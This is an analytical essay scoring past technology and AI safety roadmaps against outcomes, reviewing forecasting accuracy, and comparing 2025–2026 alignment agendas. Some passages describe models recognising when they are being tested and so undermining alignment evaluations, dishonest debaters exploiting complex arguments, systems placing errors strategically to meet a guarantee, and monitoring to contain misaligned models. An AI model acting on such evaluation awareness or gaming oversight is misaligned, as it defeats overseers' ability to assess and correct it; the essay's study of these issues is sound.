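The plans covered so far range from an act of Congress to an essay by the head of an AI company. The table compares sixteen of them and leaves out a few that contain too little to score, such as the 2015 research priorities for AI. "Too early" means the planners expected something sooner than it happened, and "too late" means they expected it later than it happened.

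| Plan | Horizon in years | Chief success | Chief error of timing | Chief omission | Expected route taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's unmanned target, 2000 | 10 and 15 | Helped prompt the DARPA races | A third of combat vehicles by 2015: too early | Soldiers' demand | None set |
| National Research Council, 2002 | 3 to 23 | Remote-controlled robots on time | Wingman: too early; machine learning: too late | Cheap attack drones | Partly |
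| DARPA driving contests, 2003–07 | 1 to 2 | Desert crossing in 2005 | First race, 2004: too early | Pedestrians and traffic lights | None set |
| Trustworthy computing, 2003 | 10 | Influenced later research agendas | End of major attacks by 2013: too early | Cryptocurrency | None set |
| Verified software, 2003–07 | 15 to 20 | Better proof tools | Million-line repository by 2022: too early | Proofs by language models | Partly |
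| Air Force *Technology Horizons*, 2010 | 7 to 10 | Named verification as an obstacle | Trusted autonomy by 2020: too early | None clear | Mostly not |
| US robotics roadmap, 2013 | 5 to 15 | Safety software for factory robots | Driving in any city by 2018: too early | Neural networks, in its plans for factory learning | Mostly not |
| Underwood's survey, 2014 | 2 to 16 | Limited Level 4 driving in 2025 | Freeways without a human backup by 2019: too early | Taxis confined to mapped areas | Mostly not |
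| MIRI's agenda, 2014 | None | Logical induction | No dates | AI that learns from human text | Mostly not |
| ERTRAC, 2015 | 5 to 15 | Warnings about law and safety evidence | Level 3 long-distance trucks by 2025: too early | Remote assistance | Mostly not |
| "Concrete Problems", 2016 | None | Rewards learned from human judgements | No dates | Models that recognise tests, as a separate problem | Partly |
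| Twenty-year AI plan, 2019 | 20 | Treated trust as a separate problem | Speech, images and combined skills by 2039: too late | Larger language models | Mostly not |
| EASA, 2020 | 1 to 15 | First guidance on time | Autonomous airliners by 2035: probably too early | AI built on explicit rules | Too soon to say |
| US robotics roadmap, 2020 | 5 to 15 | Warehouse grasping by 2025 | Large robot datasets by 2030: too late | Robots built on language models | Partly |
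| OpenAI's alignment plan, 2023 | 4 | AI that helps evaluate AI | Core problems solved by 2027: very probably too early | Monitoring of written reasoning | Partly |
| Anthropic's interpretability target, 2025 | 2 | Exposed a model's hidden awareness of tests | Reliable detection by 2027: probably too early | None clear | Partly |

Another scorer would probably choose some different successes and omissions. The columns on timing and route leave less room for opinion.

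### Capability and assurance

Engineers usually got a system to work long before they could show that it was safe. Robots finished DARPA's Urban Challenge in 2007, but good evidence that driverless taxis injure fewer people than human drivers came only in the 2020s. *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* (DeMillo and Spafford, 2025) reports little progress in twenty years on the 2003 challenge to measure computer risks as rigorously as financial ones. Some participants doubted that a common unit of risk is possible, because risk means different things to a retailer, an army and someone at home.

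Part of this pattern is true by definition, since nobody can gather evidence about a system that doesn't exist. The gap was almost two decades for driving but only a few years for the seL4 kernel, which its developers designed with a proof in mind.

Several cases count against a general rule that assurance lags behind capability. Robots' sense of touch, a capability problem, has barely improved since 2013, while factories got certified safety software on time. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries were an advance in assurance that few people expected so soon. Assurance seems to lag most where nobody can write down what safe behaviour is, or where the important failures are too rare to show up in a trial.

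### Goals with a public test

DARPA's desert race had a finish line, and vehicles crossed it on the second attempt. Regli and colleagues argue that an effective challenge needs at least a way to measure progress. They cite self-driving vehicles as an example, because the tests became steadily harder.

But Congress's target for combat vehicles and the goal of a million lines of verified code were both missed despite having clear tests. The security researchers of 2003 had agreed that every grand challenge should have a time frame and a definition of success, but many of them later said that the field had met none of the four challenges. One version of their second challenge was to build, by November 2008, a system that could count the votes in a national election with 100% accuracy. As DeMillo and Spafford explain, an American election is many thousands of separate contests under incompatible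 state and local rules, so the goal was precise but did not fit the problem.

Research also succeeded without a public contest. "Concrete Problems" set no deadline or prize for learning rewards from human judgements, but OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

Unlike the Army, the racing teams could fail without serious consequences and try again the following year. DARPA could also choose a task that looked just about possible, which is how Regli and colleagues recommend choosing challenges. Contests may therefore succeed more often partly because their organisers avoid hopeless problems. Even then, passing a test may lead to little further progress, as the Robotics Challenge showed.

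### Problems and routes

Of the twelve plans whose routes are rated in the table, researchers partly followed the expected route in six and hardly followed it in the other six. The problems were better chosen than the routes. All five problems from "Concrete Problems" still matter, and ERTRAC was right to worry about safety evidence.

The Army's combat robots are a recent example of the approach changing while the problem, keeping soldiers out of danger, has stayed the same since 2000. The Army had hoped that better navigation and AI would eventually let one operator control several vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). After the Army halted that programme, the war in Ukraine drew its attention to small ground robots, as Small Wars Journal's *Army looks to small UGVs as Ukraine war reshapes battlefield robotics*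 (2026) reports.

Still, the comparison overstates how well the authors chose problems, because "demonstrating reliability and safety" could hardly have turned out to be unimportant, whereas a forecast that trucks will drive in convoys can easily fail. Authors also missed problems. The participants in 2003 had barely considered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and had not imagined the cryptocurrency that criminals now use to collect the money. MIRI named problems in decision theory that developers have so far not needed to solve. "Concrete Problems", however, correctly predicted the route to learned rewards.

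### Demonstrations and products

Truck platoons, shuttles and five-fingered robot hands all worked in trials without coming into wide use. The same was true of the US Navy's rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. Lin (2026) recounts in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that its projectiles reached hypersonic speeds in tests. The Navy cancelled the program in 2021, after fifteen years and about $500 million, partly because the barrel wore out quickly and ships had too little electrical power.

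The National Research Council clearly confused the two stages in its 2002 study. The study opens with an imagined scene from June 2025, in which ten networked robots ambush an enemy force at a mountain pass in Central Asia. In the scene, Hunter-Killer teams already make up most of the Army's integrated forces, but the committee's own optimistic estimate was that Hunter-Killer would only become a working prototype in 2025.

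Most planners knew the difference, however. The same committee warned that making research software fit for soldiers to use could take years, and ERTRAC listed law, public acceptance and manufacturing among its challenges. For platoons and shuttles, planners wrongly assumed that enough customers would want the finished product at its price.

This explanation fits language models least well. OpenAI released ChatGPT within a year of publishing the training method behind it. A company can put new software on existing computers without building a factory, and OpenAI didn't need a regulator's approval either.

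### Errors in both directions

Fourteen of the plans have dates. The main error was a date that was too early in eleven of them and too late in two, and the 2002 Army study had both kinds of error. All three dates that were too late concern machine learning or the data for it, as we would expect if planners underestimate large-scale learning.

The other half of the explanation, that planners expect physical systems too early, is weaker. Driverless mining trucks and warehouse grippers arrived roughly on time, and the million lines of verified code were late although they are not physical. OpenAI's alignment deadline and Anthropic's interpretability target also look too early, and both concern large-scale learning. A better reading is that planners underestimated what learned systems could do and were too optimistic about how soon anyone could show that those systems were trustworthy. But only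 three cases support the claim that planners underestimated capabilities, which is thin evidence.

Lin similarly distinguishes technologies that provide physical capabilities, such as lasers and missiles, from those that organise existing equipment, such as command software and AI. Physics and manufacturing limit the first kind. Software can in principle change quickly and cheaply, but Lin adds that military certification, secrecy rules and testing slow those changes in practice.

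Lin also cites Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The evidence in the table is mixed. The 2002 committee's doubts about machine learning fit the law, but the 2019 AI plan underestimated progress within seven years, and the aircraft makers whose dates EASA published seem to have been too optimistic about a date fifteen years away. Because the law doesn't define how long the "short run" is, almost any result can be made to fit it.

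### Why planners are optimistic

Lin gives several reasons for the American military's optimism about new weapons. One is the planning fallacy, in which people schedule a project as if it will go well and ignore how long similar projects took. Another is motivated reasoning, in which people demand much more evidence for unwelcome news than for welcome news.

Military culture also encourages a "can-do" attitude. Lin quotes a RAND study of Future Combat Systems, which found a belief that managers had to stay positive to keep people motivated. Managers also have a reason to exaggerate because they compete for money. Lin calls this kind of exaggeration strategic misrepresentation.

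Lin's examples don't show how much each cause contributes. Most are oversold weapons, and an outsider can't tell a manager who is exaggerating from one who sincerely believes the schedule. Underwood's survey is slight evidence for honest error, such as the planning fallacy, over strategy. The experts answered anonymously and were not asking for a budget, but their median date for freeway driving without a human backup was still about six years too early.

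Academic roadmaps show signs of the same fallacy. DeMillo and Spafford report that the 2003 participants had estimated that ending major cyberattacks would take five years and $600 million, which they now call "a woeful underestimate". *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) observed that roadmaps in fields such as robotics rarely explain their methods in detail, and their five-, ten- and fifteen-year milestones often seem to rest on intuition. Intuitive estimates are prone to the planning fallacy because nobody has to compare the new schedule with an old one.

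Academics also have some reason to exaggerate, since the first US robotics roadmap led to a federal programme. But they usually risk less than a military programme manager, whose whole project may end if its prospects look poor.

Incentives in AI safety favor both pessimistic and optimistic predictions. A nonprofit may raise more money if a danger looks close and hard to avoid, while an AI company may win trust by promising to solve the problem in time. OpenAI may have set its four-year deadline for that reason, but Jan Leike's public complaints when he left the company suggest that he, at least, was sincere about it.

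MIRI's yearly forecasts of its own progress were not clearly optimistic. Of the seven that were wrong, four were too low and three too high. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, so they are weak evidence of how accurate a ten-year schedule from its researchers would have been.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

Some optimism is necessary because, as Lin points out, nobody will try to build a technology that everyone expects to fail. Defenders of roadmaps can also argue that accuracy is the wrong test, because people write roadmaps to raise money and agree on a direction. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many scientific ventures depend on expectations for momentum, especially before there is a product to show.

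The 2003 security conference may have had an influence that a score based only on its missed deadlines would overlook. Its purpose was to "define important questions", according to the Computing Research Association's *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing*. DeMillo and Spafford credit it with influencing three later documents, including a report to President Bush. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people from the conference also helped produce all three.

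So a missed date does not by itself make a roadmap a failure. But people act on the dates and routes in these documents. EASA, for instance, set an aggressive schedule for its own guidance because of the aircraft makers' forecasts.

A wrong route can do more lasting harm. Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that the promoters of a technology have to persuade people that one future is best, and that alternatives without early support become "dead options". Joly's example is farm research, where genetically modified crops shut out methods based on ecology. A government that had put all its AI money into the 2019 plan's priorities would have neglected the method that produced most of the progress. Companies paid for that method anyway, but a field that depends on public money might not have another source of funding.

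The funding objection is therefore partly self-defeating, because a roadmap that attracts more money does more damage when it is wrong. A roadmap could serve both purposes by stating an ambitious target alongside an honest forecast.

### Hindsight and influence

The sixteen plans are not a random sample. People remember the DARPA races because an industry followed, and they remember Congress's target because the Army missed it badly. A dull roadmap would be much less likely to appear in the table, even if all its predictions were right.

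The plans also share authors and advisers. Henrik Christensen led the robotics roadmaps and advised on the 2019 AI plan, while Dario Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and set the interpretability target. For these reasons, the tallies above are not success rates for roadmaps in general. How the cases were chosen matters less for the counterexamples, since one well-documented case can refute a claim about all roadmaps.

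Some of the planners also helped bring about what they predicted. Joly cites Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, as a promise that nearly fulfilled itself because it looked inevitable. Nerlich (2017) explains that a picture of the future prompts people to invest, and their investment brings that future closer. "Concrete Problems" deserves less credit as a forecast because some of its co-authors went on to develop learned rewards, though they deserve no less credit as researchers.

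This kind of influence makes forecasts look better than they were, so it can't excuse the misses. Congress controlled the Army's budget and still missed its own target by a wide margin. Warnings are different, because if people heed one and fix the problem, it may later look like a false alarm.

A fair sample would start from a list made before the results were known. *Public-Domain Roadmaps* (Phaal, 2011) lists more than 2,000 documents by topic, including the Pentagon's 2002–2027 roadmap for unmanned aerial vehicles, the Navy's 2004 plan for undersea vehicles and a 2010 roadmap for unmanned ground systems. Researchers could pick out every entry on autonomous systems and draw some at random from each field. One group would write a test for each dated claim without looking up the outcome, and another would apply the tests.

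The researchers would need about 96 independent claims (0.25 × (1.96/0.1)²) to estimate the share that came true with a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Because milestones in the same roadmap tend to succeed or fail together, the researchers would need several times that number, from dozens of documents.

Phaal's list covers only what was freely available online by 2011, so it leaves out secret roadmaps and probably many that their sponsors had withdrawn. It also includes documents that are roadmaps only in name, such as a community college's degree plan for torpedo technicians. The list is too old to include the AI safety agendas, which would need a separate list. That list would have to cover everything the main research groups published in a given period, including forgotten agendas.

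Random selection would not remove the planners' influence on events. To measure that influence, researchers would have to compare each goal with a similar one that had no roadmap, and good matches would be hard to find.

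## What the record implies for forecasting research progress

Researchers have scored much larger sets of technology forecasts than the sixteen plans, and found between 14% and more than 80% of them correct. Much of that range comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts. For AI, there are also surveys of researchers and, more recently, numerical forecasts that anyone can check against published results.

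### Studies of old forecasts

Kott and Perconti compare their 81 military forecasts with those in earlier studies, including the one by Fye and colleagues. In another of these studies, Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate 100 predictions from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Parente and Anderson-Parente revisited 18 forecasts made in 1981 about mental health care.

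| Study | Forecasts | Counted as right if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s for 2020 | The technology was available somewhere | 0.76 on average, with partial credit |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | The event fell close to the forecast year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Albright | 100, from 1967 for 2000 | The judges' average rating was good enough | About 45% |
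| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18, from 1981 for 2011 | It happened, or didn't, as forecast | 72% |

Forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical effects. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright found that about 80% of forecasts were right in computing and communications, and less than half in other fields. He attributed this to forecasters having a trend to extend, because computers had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967.

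Some forecasts in Kott and Perconti's list also contradict each other. One author wrote that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry laser weapons, while others expected combat aircraft to destroy enemy planes with lasers. Two other forecasts contradict each other about electromagnetic guns. At least two of the physical forecasts therefore had to fail. But leaving out two failures would raise the physical average only to about 0.68, so the gap between the two groups is probably real.

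### How the scoring rules change the result

Suppose forecasters in 2000 named ten technologies for 2020. Three arrive by 2010, four between 2015 and 2020, one in 2024, and two never arrive. Kott and Perconti would count seven as right, because they accept anything that exists by the due date. Fye and colleagues would count five, because they accept only technologies that arrive between 2014 and 2026. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues also checked whether people had adopted the technology as widely as predicted.

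The choice of forecasts also affects the measured accuracy. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge and did not count technologies that the forecasters had missed. They published in 2018, two years before the forecasts came due. This slightly disadvantaged forecasts that came true in 2019 or 2020 and favored forecasts that something would *not* exist.

None of this explains why accuracy fell from 38% to 14% as the horizon lengthened in the study by Fye and colleagues. They scored every forecast by the same rule, which allows longer forecasts a larger error in years. The longer forecasts may have covered harder subjects, but the drop is still better evidence that long-range forecasting is difficult than any comparison between studies.

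Under Albright's rule, a forecast could pass even if half the judges thought it hadn't happened yet. His judges gave 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 to a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", and 4 or 5 to failures. A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower, so it could pass with half 1s and half 3s.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, mainly criticizes Kahn and Wiener for overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. If they meant that 90 to 95% of the predictions would come true, they were right half as often as they expected. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but thinks this one fits better, because their book has a separate list of "less likely" innovations.

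Luke Muehlhauser also wrote Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting, which concluded that old exercises teach us little. Besides vague wording and missing probabilities, he gives several other reasons:

- **No baseline.** Nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, so we can't tell whether the experts beat a simple guess.
- **Missing facts.** Even a precise 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 was hard to check, because the available sources disagreed.
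- **Weak incentives.** As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever went back to check them.
- **Unknown causes.** When one forecasting method does better than another, the studies rarely show why.

The first problem also applies to roadmaps. Nobody in 2013 asked a random group of engineers when cars would be able to drive themselves in any city, so we can't know whether the predictions from the roadmap's workshops were better than that group's would have been.

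Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work avoided most of these problems. Tetlock asked experts to forecast political and economic outcomes up to 25 years ahead, and concluded that their accuracy declined towards chance by five years out. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected from that description. The results Tetlock published in 2005 included only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, because the rest had not yet come due.

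### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Some of the median predicted dates have now passed, and machines reached other milestones earlier than predicted.

| Milestone | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play the video game Angry Birds as well as the best humans | 2019 | Late; not met by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Late; robots can do it, but more slowly |
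| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | 2022, four years early |
| Drive a truck better than a person | 2027 | Not due; a few driverless routes |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | 2025, about 25 years early |

Asterisk's 2023 retrospective on the survey, *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged the researchers' overall forecast "just right". The same year, Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that progress in language models had surprised most experts. Both can be true, because early and late milestones cancel out in an overall verdict. A forecasting contest supports the second view more strongly. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by mid-2022, but it scored 50%.

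The researchers' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the group's 2023 survey, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later, although the two events are nearly the same. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the date from a survey one year before.

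Even the combined dates depend on the analyst's choices. Each person gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2030 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the analyst gets 40% by taking the mean but 20% by taking the median.

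The largest miss was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

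### Forecasts since 2025

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, also scored 18 months of newer forecasts. He included his own from August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
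| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

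These misses may not be independent. Todd explains that progress sped up after 2024 and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the old rate and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, that one mistake would make nearly every forecast on the list too low.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score, which turned out to be 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low. So "almost everyone" is too strong for forecasts about 2025, although the larger misses were again underestimates.

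The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. An earlier analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, explains that the estimate roughly halved once METR concentrated on models from 2024 onwards.

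The choice between those two rates makes a large difference to a forecast. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Over the next twenty months, a seven-month doubling time would have raised that to about 7 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time would have raised it to about 47. METR's highest figure for public models in November 2026 was 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

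The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

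*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows the danger of scoring a forecast early. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The November estimate of 27 hours is close to the median, although the tasks had changed.

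A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with OpenAI's records, which imply that its agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes. Naam converted other test scores into time horizons and estimated the matching benchmark figure at 26.7 hours, or 133 times as long.

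That figure is probably too high, because METR's 27 hours is for tasks that models complete only half the time, and the horizon at 80% must be shorter. Todd thought it was on track to reach about six hours by the end of the year, but that is 30 times as long as 12 minutes. Some of the remaining gap may come from researchers giving agents impossible or badly explained tasks, an objection that Naam also discusses. METR's trend is therefore much better for forecasting test results than how much research AI will do unaided.

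Forecasters still have to use the trend because AI may be changing the speed of research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In August, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, they all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They were right to update, but METR's estimate was uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old speed.

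### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Few forecasters have been as open about their results as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every January since. The predictions cover self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and extend to 2050.

Brooks's most accurate predictions were about how slowly machines would spread in the physical world. He predicted that driverless taxis would not run in a major American city before 2021, even with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, and that they would not run in ten such cities before 2025. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and Waymo was serving the public in about five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. Brooks also predicted that no dexterous robot hand would be generally available before 2030, which still looks reasonable.

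Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless taxis that can pick people up anywhere within a limited area. He did not expect them before 2032, but Waymo's cars already come close. In his 2026 review, he pointed out that the meaning of "self-driving" had changed since 2018, when people understood it to exclude help from remote staff. He has a point, but his original prediction did not mention remote staff, and a scorer should go by its wording.

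His AI predictions are harder to judge. He expected a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later said large language models fulfilled the prediction. They did become the next big thing, but they are a form of deep learning. The 2026 review also contains new predictions, including that robot hands in practical use will still be far worse than human hands in 2036.

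Brooks's results look better partly because many of his predictions have the form "no earlier than", which can't fail if the event is late or never happens. Todd's list has the opposite bias, since most of it concerns software tests on which models were already improving. Someone who used Brooks's dates for robots and the AI companies' dates for mathematics would have done better than someone who used either source for both.

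### Forecasting safety research

Capability forecasts work best where researchers have measured the same thing many times. Safety research has few such measures, and those can mislead, as Anthropic's alignment tests did once Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at recognising when it was being tested.

Fast progress on other tasks may not carry over to safety research either. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tasks that are harder to check. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much safety research needs this kind of judgement, so a forecaster should not assume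 that it will speed up as much as coding has.

Forecasters can still predict progress in the parts of safety research that have an agreed test. They could estimate what share of planted faults a tool will find, or how many lines of code will have a computer-checked proof. But each new model can change the problem, so a forecast needs to specify the model as well as the date. A forecast that a tool will find 90% of planted faults in the most capable model available in 2028 is much more informative than one that doesn't specify the model.

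### Scoring a rewritten milestone

The 2013 robotics roadmap's driving goal for 2018 combined two claims, that cars could drive in any modern town or city and that they would be about as safe as human drivers. The safety claim needs its own test, but the driving claim could read:

*By 31 December of the stated year, the public has been able to buy rides on ordinary streets, with no driver or attendant in the vehicle, for at least 90 days in a row in at least 25 of the 50 most populous US cities.*

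This is easier than driving in "any" city, but anyone can check it from permits and companies' published service areas. Suppose two forecasters in 2013 had given probabilities for 2018, 2023 and 2028. The optimist accepts the roadmap's forecast almost completely, while the sceptic expects a long delay.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened in time and 0 if it didn't:

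*B* = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *o*₃)²] / 3

| Deadline | Outcome | Optimist | Squared gap | Sceptic | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2028, if met | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 2028, if missed | 0 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Lower scores are better. If companies meet the 2028 deadline, the optimist scores (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.0025)/3, or about 0.48, and the sceptic scores about 0.08. If they miss it, the optimist scores about 0.78 and the sceptic about 0.15. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25 either way, which is better than the optimist's score even if companies meet the deadline.

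The score also discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who privately believes that a milestone has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 by saying so. Claiming 90% instead gives a worse expected score of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. One milestone is not enough to judge a forecaster, because its deadlines are linked. A technology that is far behind in 2018 will probably be late in 2023 too, so the optimist's two large errors mostly reflect the same mistake.

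## What the record implies for current alignment agendas

None of the main current alignment agendas has a dated milestone that a forecaster could turn into a forecast and score. Readers can still check whether an agenda separates capability from assurance, how much it depends on a single approach, whether an outsider could tell in five years that the work had succeeded, and which problems it leaves out.

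### Four agendas from 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and researchers from Chinese universities. They sorted technical research into three areas but did not rank them: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also did not agree on how soon people might lose control of AI, since some experts think it likely within several years and others think it implausible.

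A second meeting led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, who led the writing, added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand AI failures and misuse. They explained that a year of growing incidents had shown prevention was not enough. They warned that a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible within months or years, but set no dates for the research that might prevent one.

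*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's agenda. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It focuses on people who misuse models and on models that knowingly act against their developer's intentions. The first defence against misaligned models is good oversight, which AI would help provide because the paper expects models to surpass human judgement. For example, two copies of a model could each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. If the model still turns out misaligned, monitoring and restricted access should contain it, much as a company guards against a disloyal employee.

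Shah and colleagues state their assumptions unusually clearly. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, expect it to come from today's methods, and think it could speed up its own development. They also assume its abilities will not jump suddenly without a similar jump in inputs such as computing power.

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, also from 2025, begins its alignment work with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide its other flaws. The institute looks further ahead than DeepMind, to superintelligence. It wants "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have a stated property if its training has enough time, data and other resources. Its alignment team drafts a safety case, finds the gaps, and offers each gap to specialists in fields such as game theory.

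The team's main example is debate, in which models argue before a judge. In a post about the agenda, UK AISI lists four claims that a developer would have to defend: that the model has learned to debate well, that good debating means giving correct answers, that the model will behave much the same in real use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

That last claim is hard to defend. Suppose a system answers a million questions with a guaranteed error rate of one in a thousand, and 100 of the questions are critical. If the errors fall at random, it will get 0.1 critical questions wrong on average. If it can choose where to make its errors, it can get all 100 wrong and still meet the guarantee.

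| Agenda | Comes first | Assurance treated separately? | One route? | Could an outsider judge success by 2031? | Teams of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2025 | No ranking | Yes | No | For a few measurable parts | One paragraph |
| Singapore, 2026 | No ranking | Yes | No | For a few measurable parts | A short section, and a principle for managing risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Oversight, for misaligned models | Yes | One kind of model, several methods | Only if the company publishes its evidence | Mostly out of scope |
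| UK AISI, 2025 | Honesty, for alignment | Yes | Mainly debate at first | For theorems; hardly for real systems | Scattered under other headings |

The similarities between these agendas are weaker evidence than they look, because the 2025 Singapore Consensus drew on existing agendas, including DeepMind's and AISI's, and some people contributed to several of the documents.

### Assurance, routes and tests

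All four agendas separate assurance from capability better than most older plans did. Shah and colleagues, for example, devote sections to stress tests and safety cases. But the tests have become less trustworthy. The 2026 Singapore edition reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not draw reliable conclusions about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because its output so often included remarks that it was being tested.

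The Singapore lists are so broad that they can hardly favor the wrong route, but that breadth also means they don't help a funder choose between routes. DeepMind deliberately bets on one kind of model because it wants safeguards it could add quickly to the systems it already builds. Shah and colleagues suggest that longer-term research, such as agent foundations and formal methods, also deserves investment.

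UK AISI's alignment work is the most vulnerable to a wrong choice of research approach. The Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI launched, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The fund accepts proposals on any approach, but UK AISI acknowledges that many of its published questions focus on debate and similar oversight methods.

Debate also has a known flaw. A dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so complicated that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to find the error. Theory predicts that training by debate will not reliably produce honest systems unless researchers solve this problem.

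UK AISI has partly protected its work against the failure of debate by dividing it into smaller problems. One reader commented on its post that he did not expect debate to succeed but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. The verified software initiative benefited similarly when its proof checkers turned out to be useful for an approach that nobody had planned.

Few of the agendas' goals are stated so that an outsider could judge whether they had been met. A trained reader can check a theorem about debate, but the theorem doesn't show that a real model is honest. AISI proposes a more practical test, in which one team trains bad behaviour into a model and another applies an alignment method without knowing what the first team did. The method is scored by how much of the bad behaviour remains. If AISI named a model, a passing score and a date, the result would be about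 as easy to judge as that of a desert race for autonomous vehicles.

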